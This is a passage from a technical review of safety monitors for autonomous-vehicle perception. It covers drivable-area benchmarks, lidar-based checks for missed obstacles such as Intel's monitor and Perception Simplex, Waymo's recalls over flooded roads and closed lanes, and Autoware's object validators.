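This faulty map would get a higher pixel score than any real system on one of the standard tests. KITTI's *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013* (2013), a benchmark with 289 training and 290 test images, ranks methods by their best F1 score in the top-down view. The leading entry for marked urban roads scores 97.31%, and the top eight are within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

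The leader's precision is 97.36%, so 2.64% of the area it labels as road is something else. If it labelled a 40 m by 7 m stretch as road, about 7.4 m² of that would be wrong, roughly the footprint of a small car. The score does not show whether these errors are spread harmlessly along the kerb or form a single patch in the middle of the lane.

The position of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose the network handles the kerb opening correctly but misses four adjacent road cells in one row across the street. The F1 score is 98.3%, almost the same as before, but only 2 m of the street's width remains open there, so a vehicle 2.2 m wide would have to stop.

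KITTI also has a behaviour-based test for this problem. It fits a corridor 2.2 m wide to the network's estimate of the vehicle's own lane and evaluates the result at 20, 30 and 40 m. A lane estimate with such a blockage 12 m ahead should fail at all three distances. The test is less useful for the kerb opening, because it mainly measures whether the vehicle could follow its lane, and the corridor straight ahead is still correct. A planner swerving right to avoid a child could still steer into the strip.

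A rule layer also needs a test that counts the vehicle-sized positions the estimate wrongly permits. It should look further ahead on fast roads, because 40 m is enough only up to about 56 km/h under the braking assumptions above.

### Maps and learned fallbacks in earlier designs

*High-Level Interpretation of Urban Road Maps* (Fernández, Muñoz-Bulnes and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that combined a neural network with an ordinary navigation map. The map supplied the road's type, shape and number of lanes. The network labelled the road pixels, and hand-crafted methods found kerbs, markings and vegetation. The software then fitted a geometric model of the street to all this evidence. The team chose a simple map because detailed ones took about 2 GB per kilometre and were hard to keep up to date. Storage has become cheaper since then, but maps still go out of date.

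Michalke and colleagues at Bosch reversed the usual arrangement by using a network as the fallback for a hand-written method. Their car normally followed lane markings using a geometric model of the lines, which works well in good conditions but fails in heavy rain or when the markings have faded. For those cases, they trained a small network with about 660,000 parameters to label the corridor in the car's own lane, up to the vehicle ahead.

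A "lane monitor" controls the switch between the detected lane lines and the network's corridor. It checks how steadily and for how long the software has tracked the lines, and compares the current scene with recordings in which line detection worked. If the lines are unstable and the scene is unlike those recordings, the system blends in the network's corridor and eventually switches to it.

On about 500 test frames, the network's corridor overlapped the hand-labelled one by 97.6% on average (shared area divided by combined area). Michalke and colleagues then tested the network on 17 difficult 30-second sequences. They counted a frame as usable if the corridor was 2 to 6 m wide and longer than the distance the car covers in 0.7 seconds.

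| Condition | Sequences | Usable frames, line detection | Usable frames, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun after rain | 2 | 21% | 95% |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Faded lines | 6 | 44% | 75% |
| "Coke cleavages" (probably seams in the road surface) | 3 | 97% | 99% |
| Direct sunlight | 3 | 82% | 72% |

The network kept steering available, with no gap longer than five frames, in 11 of the 17 sequences, compared with 2 for line detection. The network is clearly better in rain, but in direct sunlight, which was missing from its training data, switching to it would make things worse. The lane monitor assesses the lines and the scene, but not how well the network performs in that scene.

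The criterion for a usable frame is also lenient. A corridor in the wrong lane passes if its width and length are plausible. At 30 m/s, the corridor needs to be only 21 m long, but braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 90 m, so the check is far too weak for deciding whether a speed is safe. It was acceptable in the test because Michalke and colleagues used the corridor only for steering and the car had a separate radar-based cruise control.

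### Recent work on free space and road slope

Before deep learning, the most effective methods fitted planes or curved surfaces to the road. *A glance over the past decade* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that uneven roads, which are common, can make these methods less effective. Neural networks do much better, but those that use only camera images remain sensitive to light and weather, so much recent work adds depth measurements.

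*SG-RoadSeg+* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds the road with a stereo camera. The camera's two images show each point at slightly different positions, and this shift, called disparity, is larger for closer points. On a flat road, disparity decreases at a constant rate from the bottom of the image towards the horizon. The software subtracts this expected value at every pixel, so flat road gets nearly the same value everywhere, while kerbs and potholes stand out. It also uses the direction each surface faces, which is not enough by itself because pavements and car roofs face upwards too.

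With these changes, the network improved on its predecessor by up to 0.73% in overlap and 0.51% in F-score. Adding the same depth information to other networks that combine images with geometry improved them more, by 6.44% and 3.27%. Training also penalizes the network if the disparities in its estimated free space do not fit the expected straight line. This geometric rule applies during training, not as a check afterwards, so it may improve the average result but cannot prevent the network from breaking the rule on a new road.

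A better estimate of the road's slope improves the top-down projection. *Monocular Ground Normal Prediction for the Road Ahead* (Markó, Rózsa and colleagues, 2026) estimates the slope with one camera and a motion sensor. A network matches points on the road between two successive frames. The software calculates the tilt of the road surface from how the points move and rejects physically impossible solutions. It then moves the previous estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new one. If that fraction were 20%, the estimate would still be off by about 11% of a sudden change in slope after ten frames.

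Markó and colleagues recorded a new data set with steeper hills because most earlier methods had been tested on KITTI's fairly flat roads. In their tests, their slope estimates were more accurate and steadier than those of existing methods. The software measures the slope around 6 m ahead, which they chose to exceed the distance the car travels before it reacts. If the car takes one second to react, 6 m is enough only below about 22 km/h. The method describes the road as a single plane, so it can correct the projection but cannot detect a kerb.

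### Two designs from patents

Patents describe some complete rule layers in more detail than research papers do, but they do not show whether anyone uses these designs or how well they work.

*Method to define safe drivable area for automated driving system* (Liu and Qu, 2022), a patent assigned to Baidu, describes a safety monitor that runs alongside the main driving software. The monitor keeps a coverage area for each sensor and adjusts it using fixed objects on a detailed map. It enlarges a camera's area if the camera correctly locates a mapped sign outside it, and shrinks the area if the camera misses a sign inside it that another sensor finds. The monitor discards sensor data from outside these areas and can slow the car if the coverage is too small for its speed.

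The monitor also lists the objects that matter for safety, including fixed objects from the map, and works out which areas are clear of them. These safe areas may include the roadside or a parking area that the main software has not considered. If a listed object is missing from the data that remain, or the planned path leaves the safe areas, the car drives to a safe place and stops. Otherwise, the monitor can pass on the driving commands unchanged or limit them.

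Adjusting the range to current conditions is sensible, but this rule would not shrink the coverage area when fog hides a sign from both sensors. If the sign is on the safety list, failing to detect it can still trigger a stop, whereas an unmapped obstacle that all sensors miss triggers nothing. Although the monitor runs separately from the main software, it also gets its sensor data, map objects and list of detected objects from that software, so the two share many possible causes of failure.

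*Navigation with Drivable Area Detection* uses the drivable area as a backup when the car can no longer locate itself on its map. One controller plans a normal trajectory from the route, the map and the detected objects. This trajectory can exceed some limits, such as the edge of the lane, at a calculated penalty. A second controller ignores the lanes and treats the edge of the drivable area as a hard limit. It also caps the speed based on the free space within sensor range. The vehicle controller selects one of the two trajectories, but how it chooses is not specified in the claims.

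The second controller lets the car continue slowly instead of stopping or asking a remote operator for help. Its hard limit is the edge of the area that a camera network labels as drivable, so the limit is only as reliable as those labels. If the network labels a flooded underpass as drivable, the controller will keep the car inside the labeled area and still drive it into the water.

### Ground that passes every rule

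A flooded road is difficult to judge because it is level, wide, connected to the ground under the vehicle and marked as road on the map. A height rule finds no step, and a sensor that detects the water's surface does not measure its depth. If the map stores the height of the road, the vehicle could subtract it from the measured height of the water's surface to get the depth, but it would have to know its own height to within a few centimetres.

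Holes are hard to measure from a distance because sensors view the road at a shallow angle. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the line of sight to a hole 20 m ahead drops only about 4 cm over half a metre. The camera can therefore see only about the top 4 cm of the far wall of a half-metre-long hole, whether the hole is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. Training examples are also scarce. Fan and colleagues describe a data set of more than 10,000 simulated stereo images with copies of real potholes, which researchers created because large sets of labelled road images were lacking.

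Fresh concrete has the right height, width and slope, and it may look smoother than the old road. The only sign that a vehicle must keep off it may be a cone or a strip of tape. The ground in a closed lane is often good, so no geometric rule can exclude it. On a motorway, the gaps between cones are usually much wider than a car, so they pass the corridor rule. The software needs an extra rule that treats a row of cones as a continuous barrier, and that rule works only if a learned detector finds enough of the cones. An outdated map makes this worse by showing the closed lane as open.

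### Robotaxi recalls over water and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls show that such cases occur. In 2025, the company recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Three of its 2026 recalls concerned ground the cars should not have entered.

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, floodwater from a creek swept another one away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, states that the second car had detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but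 did not stop.

Perception therefore worked, at least in part, but the response was wrong. Waymo did not explain in the filing why the software continued. A stricter rule would lower the permitted speed to zero before the edge of any water that might be too deep. From 40 mph, a stop at 5 m/s² takes 32 m, so the software would have to detect the danger at least that far ahead. The vehicle would also stop for some harmless puddles, which is risky on a fast road. As a temporary remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

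A second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. In six incidents in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

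The second cause is how rules rank against each other. If a closed lane only adds a penalty to a path, that path can still rank best when the alternatives have larger penalties. A complete ban would prevent this, but it would also stop the car from entering a closed lane to avoid an otherwise certain crash. Waymo's update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

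The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. In another case, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, with the freeway ban as the interim remedy.

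## Checking for missed obstacles with lidar geometry

The rules for grip and drivable area correct what perception reports about the ground. A missed object is harder to correct because the object list contains no entry to check, so a monitor needs its own evidence that something is on the road. Lidar suits this because most solid bodies reflect its light, whether or not they resemble anything in the training data. The monitor only has to establish that something solid is there and that the learned detector has reported nothing at that spot, so it can flag a mattress or an overturned trailer without recognising it.

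The road reflects lidar light just as obstacles do, so a monitor can make the car brake constantly by mistaking road for an obstacle, or let it drive into a low obstacle by mistaking the obstacle for road. Intel Labs and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each published a design for this problem in the early 2020s. The detectors and simulators they used are now old, but both teams gave enough detail for readers to work through the rules by hand.

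### Comparing an object list with an occupancy grid

Intel's earlier monitor shows the basic comparison. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, divide a 100 m by 100 m square around the vehicle into cells 0.5 m wide. Each lidar point on an obstacle raises the probability that something occupies its cell. The result is an occupancy grid, a top-down map of these probabilities. The monitor then lays the detector's objects over the grid, slightly enlarged to allow for measurement errors, and applies two tests:

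- If no cell under a reported object has a probability of at least 0.8, the object is a false alarm.
- If a cell has a probability above 0.8 and no reported object covers it, the detector has missed something.

Suppose the detector reports one car, which covers cells with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The highest value is 0.95, so the monitor accepts the car. If a cell 3 m to the left has a probability of 0.9 and no reported object covers it, the monitor reports a missed obstacle there.

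Both tests are lenient. A single occupied cell confirms a whole object, so a bollard could confirm a lorry that doesn't exist. A missed pedestrian close to a parked car also causes no conflict if the car's enlarged box covers her.

The cell size limits how small a position error the monitor can detect. An object can shift within its cells without changing the grid, and the worst case is a diagonal shift. Buerkle and colleagues calculate the smallest error that the monitor is certain to detect as

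√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + measurement uncertainty.

With a margin of 0.1 m, the first term is 0.85 m for 0.5 m cells and 0.42 m for 0.2 m cells. They consider errors of about 1 m critical because these can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a kerb. The formula applies to objects reported as further away than they are. Errors that place an object too close are harder to detect this way, but they only make the vehicle more cautious.

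To test the monitor, the researchers took the true object positions from the CARLA driving simulator and shifted some of them. With 0.5 m cells, the monitor reliably detected shifts from about 0.7 m. At a busy simulated intersection, however, it detected only about 90% of even the large errors, because other objects hid some of the shifted ones from the lidar. The detection rate was similar on real lidar recordings from the nuScenes data set.

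The grid check took 12 milliseconds on a fast desktop processor and 18 on a low-power one of a type that could meet automotive safety standards. Both times were shorter than the 50 to 100 milliseconds between sensor updates in the tests. The same monitor also checked whether each object's motion was physically possible, which covers speed errors that don't appear in a grid of positions.

### Finding the road surface first

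The 2021 design assumed that the software could easily remove lidar points on the road before filling the grid. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Safe Perception* that this is difficult in practice, and their next monitor deals mainly with this step.

The software first arranges the lidar points as an image, with one row for each laser and one column for each direction. If two points fall on the same pixel, it keeps the nearer one. In each column, it starts with the lowest point, which should lie on the road just in front of the vehicle, and moves upward from point to point. It counts the points as road while the slope between neighbouring points stays below 5°. A steeper slope marks the start of an obstacle, and the software takes the height of the road in that direction from the last point before the obstacle.

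A slope of 5° rises about 9 cm per metre. With a 5° limit, the check would classify the foot of a 10% ramp, which rises at 5.7°, as the start of an obstacle when the car is on level ground. Buerkle and colleagues chose the limit because it worked well in their tests, but it may not suit every hilly town.

Once the road height is known, each point gets an obstacle score between 0 and 1. Points on the road score 0, as do points high enough for the vehicle to pass underneath. Points clearly above the road but below that clearance height score 1. The score for points just above the road depends on the slope, because these points could belong to a bump or to the bottom of a bumper.

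Two learned filters help with the uncertain points. One is a neural network that estimates from the lidar data the probability that an object of any kind occupies a given cell. The other labels each pixel of the camera image as car, road, sky and so on. The software projects each lidar point into this image and calculates a camera score from the pixel it lands on and the eight around it. The central pixel provides half of the score, so a point whose own pixel is labelled road or sky cannot score above 0.5.

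The fusion rule combines the obstacle score *O*, the lidar network's score *N* and the camera score *S*. It keeps a point if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise deletes it:

1. *O* > 0.9
2. *O* > 0.5 and *N* > 0.6
3. *O* > 0.5 and *S* > 0.9
4. *O* > 0.5, *S* > 0.7 and *N* > 0.2

The remaining points fill the occupancy grid, which the monitor compares with the detector's object list as before. The table applies the rule to four invented points.

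| Point | *O* | *N* | *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of an overturned trailer that neither network recognises | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Kept |
| Lower edge of a car's bumper | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Kept |
| Sharp bump in the road | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Deleted |
| Flat piece of debris that both networks recognise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Deleted |

The trailer case motivated this design. When the geometry clearly shows that a lidar point belongs to an obstacle, the learned filters can't delete it, so a gap in their training data can't hide a large obstacle. Buerkle and colleagues call this "overlook prevention".

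If a debris point has an obstacle score of 0.5 or less, the rule deletes it regardless of the filters, even when both networks score it very highly. If the main detector also misses the debris, the vehicle drives over it. A fifth condition could keep low points that both networks score very highly. It would add some false alarms but could not delete any obstacle that the present rule keeps.

### Results on the Lyft data

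Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from Lyft's automated vehicles. The main detector was PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data. The test area contained 3,046 labelled objects.

| Setup | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Height rule alone, keeping scores above 0.9 | 15 | 41 |
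| Height rule alone, keeping scores above 0.5 | 4 | 539 |
| Full monitor alone | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 with the monitor | 4 | 62 |
| PointPillars at 0.2 with the monitor | 4 | 124 |

Adding the monitor to PointPillars at a threshold of 0.5 cut misses from 90 to 4 but raised false alarms from 9 to 62. Lowering the detector's own threshold to 0.2 did worse on both counts, with 20 misses and 115 false alarms. The detector was also very sensitive to this threshold. In one scene, changing it by 0.1 made the detector miss a lorry directly ahead. Even at 0.3, the detector missed a cyclist in plain view.

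The monitor missed four vehicles, all almost completely hidden behind other cars that it did detect. A car that brakes for the nearer vehicle would not reach the hidden one, so these misses hardly matter.

The learned filters contribute more to the result than the name "overlook prevention" suggests. The monitor missed 15 objects with the strict height rule alone, and the filters recovered 11 of them. Those 11 were in the uncertain range, where the design does not protect against mistakes by the networks. The filters also removed most of the false alarms from the sensitive height rule without losing any objects. The strict rule's 15 misses are therefore a better measure of what the hand-written part can do by itself.

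The PointPillars detector found none of the four objects that the monitor missed. The vehicle still needs the detector because the planner requires each object's size, class and speed, and the monitor only marks cells as occupied.

Buerkle and colleagues found several sources of false alarms from the monitor, including branches over the road, bushes at the roadside and spray behind a car on a wet surface. Some false alarms resulted from map errors that placed part of the pavement on the road. Braking for a branch may be right if it hangs low enough.

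The test was easier than real driving in several ways. It covered only the area up to 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to the side. A distance of 36 m is enough to stop from about 53 km/h, assuming one second of reaction time and braking at 5 m/s². Within that area, the test counted only objects on mapped road, so it would have left out a child on the pavement about to run into the road. Any overlap between an occupied cell and a labelled object counted as a detection, even if the cell touched only one corner of a lorry.

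Buerkle and colleagues also tested on about 5% of the frames from each scene and trained the networks on the rest. The networks had therefore been trained on the same streets, often with the same vehicles in view, and would probably do worse in a new city. The height rule required no training, although the researchers may have tuned its limits on similar scenes. PointPillars and the monitor used the same lidar, so the test doesn't cover sensor faults that affect both. Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other types of sensor.

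### Why braking does not require an object class

The Illinois design, Perception Simplex, uses no learned models in its check. It applies the Simplex idea of a simple, verifiable backup to obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues began by working out how little information the backup needs.

Their main argument is that a car can avoid hitting an obstacle without knowing what it is. If three obstacles each cover an area of ground, a path is safe if it avoids each area, which is the same as avoiding their combined area. The car therefore needs to know which ground is occupied, but not where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what kind of object each one is.

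This holds for where obstacles are now, but the car also has to allow for where they will be in the next few seconds. Knowing an obstacle's class helps to predict this, because a pedestrian and a motorcycle can move very differently. Perception Simplex doesn't use classes, so it assumes the worst and calculates all the ground that an obstacle could reach, given its measured position and speed and an assumed maximum acceleration. There is a risk of collision if the car's planned path could meet the obstacle within that ground before the car can stop. Without a class, the assumed acceleration has to be high enough for the most agile road user, so the car will sometimes brake because it assumes a pedestrian could accelerate like a motorcycle. It will also brake for some harmless things, such as an empty cardboard box.

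Other requirements become simpler too. The height of an obstacle matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath. The check may underestimate an obstacle's distance but not overestimate it, and it can ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle. The safety layer runs alongside the main driving software and brakes if it finds an obstacle that poses a collision risk and that the main software has not reported.

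### The smallest obstacle that the lidar can detect

Bansal and colleagues detected obstacles with Depth Clustering, an algorithm that Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss published in 2016. Like the Intel monitor, it goes through each column of lidar points from the bottom up. It calculates the angle of the line between neighbouring points, which is about 0° on a level road and 90° on a vertical surface. If this angle changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, it counts the upper point and everything above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

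Because the algorithm is so simple, Bansal and colleagues could derive a detectability model, which states exactly when it will detect an obstacle. Suppose the lidar is at height *H* above a level road and an obstacle with a vertical face stands at distance *D*. A beam that points down at an angle *ξ* reaches the obstacle at a height of

*H* − *D* tan *ξ*.

Take the lowest beam that hits the obstacle, the next beam above it, and the last beam that hits the road in front. According to their Theorem 1, the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of two conditions holds:

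1. The obstacle is tall enough for the beam above to hit it as well.
2. Only the lowest beam hits it, but the line from the last road point up to that hit is steeper than 10°.

The first condition is sufficient because the line between two points on a vertical face has an angle of 90°. The angle goes from 0° on the road to 90° on the face in two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the threshold. For the second condition, the formula in the published theorem has the wrong beam, but the proof uses the correct one, which is the last beam to hit the road.

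This example uses the height of the main lidar in Waymo's public data set, 2.184 m, and an obstacle 30 m away. It assumes that the three beams point down at 4.27°, 3.95° and 3.63°, about the average spacing for this sensor. The 4.27° beam hits the road at 29.25 m, just in front of the obstacle. The 3.95° beam reaches the obstacle 11 cm above the road, and the 3.63° beam reaches it at 28 cm.

An obstacle at least 28 cm tall meets the first condition. A 20 cm obstacle gets only one hit, 11 cm high and 75 cm behind the last road point. The line between those two points rises at 8.5°, so the algorithm classifies the hit as road and misses the obstacle.

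When the car has moved 40 cm closer, the 3.95° beam hits the obstacle 14 cm above the road and only 35 cm behind the last road point. The line between these two points rises at 22°, so the algorithm detects the obstacle. The smallest detectable height therefore jumps up and down as the car approaches. To get a usable rule, Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the peaks in this height and guarantee detection only for obstacles taller than that line.

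The extended model covers obstacles with sloping faces, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and noisy measurements. For Waymo's sensor, the smallest detectable height stayed below 0.5 m out to 75 m in the three plotted cases. A limit of 0.5 m is low enough to detect cars and most standing people, but the car may need to be closer to detect a tyre or a person lying on the road.

The theorem covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete algorithm then groups points into obstacles and filters out noise, which reduces false alarms but could also remove a small obstacle. Bansal and colleagues list these later steps as future work, so the proof does not yet cover all the code that would run in the car.

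### From detection range to a speed limit

A known detection range leads directly to a speed limit. If the car brakes at *a*, the system takes *L* seconds to react and *D* is the distance available for stopping, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

This is the braking formula from the start of the report with the reaction time added. (The published version puts the last term inside the root, which does not follow from the equation it is meant to solve.) According to Theorem 4, a car that stays below this speed will not hit a stationary obstacle of at least the specified height, even if the main software misses it.

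For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking at 7.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.01 seconds and a stationary saloon car as the obstacle. This limit implies a stopping distance of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. The lidar's 32 beams are spread over about 41°, leaving gaps so wide that detection is guaranteed only at close range. The limit would rise with more beams but not with a longer range alone.

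The other inputs are optimistic. Braking at 7.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.76, which means dry asphalt. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.3, the same 21 m would allow only about 11 m/s (40 km/h). The assumed reaction time is also shorter than the one the researchers measured. The safety layer took about 8 ms on average and up to 48 ms in the worst case, not counting the wait for new sensor data. With a 48 ms reaction time, the speed limit falls to 17.4 m/s, and adding 100 ms for the next lidar scan lowers it to 16.7 m/s. A guarantee should use the worst case, even though the difference is small at this speed.

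### Tests with injected faults

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo as the main driving software. The car approached a vehicle in its lane at initial speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 m. They compared three setups:

- Apollo drives alone.
- Apollo fails at the start and the car brakes immediately, which is the best possible outcome for safety.
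- Apollo drives, but the researchers delete the obstacle from its object list, so only the safety layer can respond.

Ten runs for each combination made 2,400 in total. At initial speeds below the limit, the car with deleted obstacles did as well as the car that braked immediately. Even immediate braking cannot prevent some collisions, since a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop within 10 m. Above the limit, deleted obstacles led to more collisions than immediate braking, as the theory predicts. The car still stopped in time in some of these runs, partly because the algorithm can detect obstacles beyond its guaranteed range and partly because false alarms made it brake early. The initial speeds rose in steps of 5 m/s, so the tests at 15 and 20 m/s do not show whether the limit is exactly 17.71 m/s.

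The researchers also ran the detection algorithm on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's data set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted frame by frame. Excluding those that were too close for the main lidar or posed no risk of collision left 7,565. The algorithm detected 7,402 of these, according to an automatic test that required it to cover at least 75% of an obstacle's near side and overestimate the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%.

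Bansal and colleagues then inspected the other 163 by eye. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no missed obstacles. These explanations are plausible, but because the people who judged the cases had also designed the system, a blind review would be more convincing. The 7,565 obstacles are also far from independent, because the same parked car can appear in dozens of frames.

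This evaluation counted misses but not false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the safety layer would brake unnecessarily. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, false alarms caused some extra braking with little effect on speed. A single drive is not enough to judge whether passengers would accept the system.

### Conditions behind the guarantee

The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid within range returns a measurable signal. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can break this assumption, and so can rain, fog, dust and smoke. Each obstacle also has to be wide enough for a beam to hit it, or about 17 cm at 75 m. At least one beam has to reach the road in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's main lidar, the first road point is 6.7 m away, so anything closer requires additional sensors lower on the car.

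Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for bad weather. Haze weakens the beam about ten times as strongly per metre as clear air, and dense fog about a hundred times. If the lidar needs the same minimum signal in all conditions, its range shrinks by the same factor, from 75 m in clear air to 7.5 m in haze and 0.75 m in dense fog. With braking at 5 m/s² and no reaction time, the safe speed falls from 27 m/s (99 km/h) in clear air to 9 m/s (31 km/h) in haze. In haze, the main lidar could detect obstacles only between 6.7 and 7.5 m away.

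The rule probably exaggerates the effect of haze because it ignores how reflected light spreads out on its way back, which limits a lidar's range even in clear air. For a speed limit, it is better to err on the side of caution. The car still needs a measurement of its current range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods. If the car uses a range of 75 m when the true range is 30 m, it may travel at 27 m/s when only 17 m/s is safe, and the proof no longer applies.

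The guarantee also covers only one type of fault, the main software's failure to detect an obstacle, and it holds only if the obstacle is stationary or moving away. The safety layer can respond only by braking. If a deer jumps onto the road and the main software misses it, the safety layer brakes. It releases the brakes once the main software detects the deer, even if the car then hits the animal. Bansal and colleagues accept this because swerving or braking hard could cause a worse crash, and the safety layer cannot choose between them.

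For this reason, the design might not have prevented the Tempe crash, although Bansal and colleagues cite it as part of their motivation. The safety layer would have matched its own obstacle with the object that Uber's software was already tracking, so it would not have braked. The software's error was in the object's predicted path, which this comparison doesn't check.

Neither design can find an object that is completely hidden from the car's own lidar. The car can reasonably ignore an object that stays behind a wall or a parked van, but not a child who is about to run out. A later paper, *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* by Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, therefore proposes checking a vehicle's perception against sensors with other viewpoints, in the infrastructure and in other vehicles. This only works if such sensors are nearby and their data arrives in time.

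### How Autoware validates objects

Open-source driving software now includes similar checks, though usually without proofs. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0, which by default runs a learned lidar detector called CenterPoint alongside a clustering method that needs no object classes. The clustering pipeline removes the ground, deletes points that match a stored 3D map, groups the remaining points and discards groups outside the mapped lanes. The tracker can start following an object from one of these groups alone, so an object that CenterPoint misses can still reach the planner. The tracker does not rely on the group's size or orientation.

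The obstacle points also go directly to the planner. A module in Autoware's *Obstacle Stop Planner* inserts a stop into the planned path when stationary points lie on it, whatever object they belong to. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a last-resort module for low speeds of about 15 km/h, which also uses lidar points as obstacles. TIER IV explains in its version of the documentation that the module considers only the closest point on the car's path, because if that point is far enough away, the others are too. Depending on how earlier steps filter the points, the module may not react to obstacles close to the ground, which are also a weakness of the Intel and Illinois designs.

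Autoware's object validators work in the opposite direction. According to Autoware's *detected_object_validation*, they exist to eliminate obvious false positives. They can delete objects from the detector's list but never add one. There are four:

- The point validator deletes an object with too few lidar points on it.
- The grid validator deletes an object that lies mostly in free space.
- The lane filter deletes objects outside the mapped lanes.
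- The position filter deletes objects outside a rectangle around the car.

Autoware's *obstacle pointcloud based validator* can adjust the number of lidar points it requires according to an object's distance, because distant objects return fewer points. However, the default minimum and maximum are both 10, so the validator appears to require 10 points at any distance up to 70 m, where validation ends.

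Small objects can return fewer lidar points than the validator requires. Suppose a traffic cone is 70 cm tall and 20 cm wide on average, and the lidar takes a measurement every 0.32° vertically and 0.14° horizontally. The cone would return about 11 points at 30 m but only 6 at 40 m, so the validator would delete a correct detection at the longer distance. A user described a similar problem with an older version in the Autoware bug report *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*. CenterPoint detected the cones only occasionally, and the validator then removed those detections. Missing cones is serious where they close a lane, and in this case the check itself caused the miss. Lower thresholds for small classes would help, and the settings allow a separate value for each class.

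Autoware's *occupancy grid based validator* describes a grid validator that uses the occupancy grid to calculate how much of each object's area is occupied or unknown rather than free. By default, it deletes an object if that share is below 60%. Counting unknown cells with occupied ones is sensible because lidar usually hits only the near sides of a car and leaves the cells behind them unknown. The validator supports only vehicles represented as boxes, so it does not suit pedestrians.

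By default, the lane and position filters apply only to objects of unknown class. The lane filter deletes such an object if it is outside a mapped lane, with no extra margin. The position filter keeps it only if it is up to 100 m ahead and within 10 m to either side. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians remain on the list wherever they are. The filters remove many bushes and signs, but they also remove an unrecognised animal at the roadside until it steps into the lane. Like Uber's rule for objects labelled "other", these filters are weakest for the unusual objects that a learned detector is most likely to get wrong.

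Autoware also lets developers replace the hand-written ground removal with PTv3, a neural network that assigns a class to every lidar point. The documentation recommends this type of network for vegetation and traffic cones, which object detectors often miss. But the obstacle points that could reveal CenterPoint's mistakes then come from another learned model. If PTv3 labels an unfamiliar object as road, the object disappears from the clusters and from the points sent to the planner. Developers could avoid this by also running the hand-written ground filter and keeping any point it clearly identifies as an obstacle, as Intel's fusion rule does.

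## Testing detections for plausibility and consistency over time

Some perception errors are visible in the object list. A pedestrian 5 m tall, or a lorry that has jumped 10 m sideways since the last frame, indicates an error whatever the other sensors measured. Plausibility rules test each object against physical limits, while consistency rules compare it with earlier frames or with another sensor's detections. Both need little computation because they work on a short list of boxes instead of raw sensor data.

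The table gives an example of each common rule, with illustrative thresholds. A real hazard can break any of them.

| What the rule tests | Example | Real hazard that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A pedestrian is 0.8 to 2.2 m tall | Someone lying on the road |
| Contact with the ground | The bottom of the box is within 0.3 m of the road surface | Pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car |
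| Speed | A pedestrian moves at 15 km/h or less | Scooter rider with the label "pedestrian" |
| Persistence | An object disappears only at the image edge or behind something nearer | Cyclist whom the detector misses for half a second |
| Sensor agreement | Every lidar object overlaps a camera object | Pedestrian in dark clothes whom only the lidar detects |
| Confirmation | An object appears in at least 3 of 5 frames | Child who has just run out between parked cars |

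### Limits on size, position and speed

SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, has a hand-written "rule engine" for such checks. Its developers, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, give as an example the rule that pedestrians don't fly (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022).

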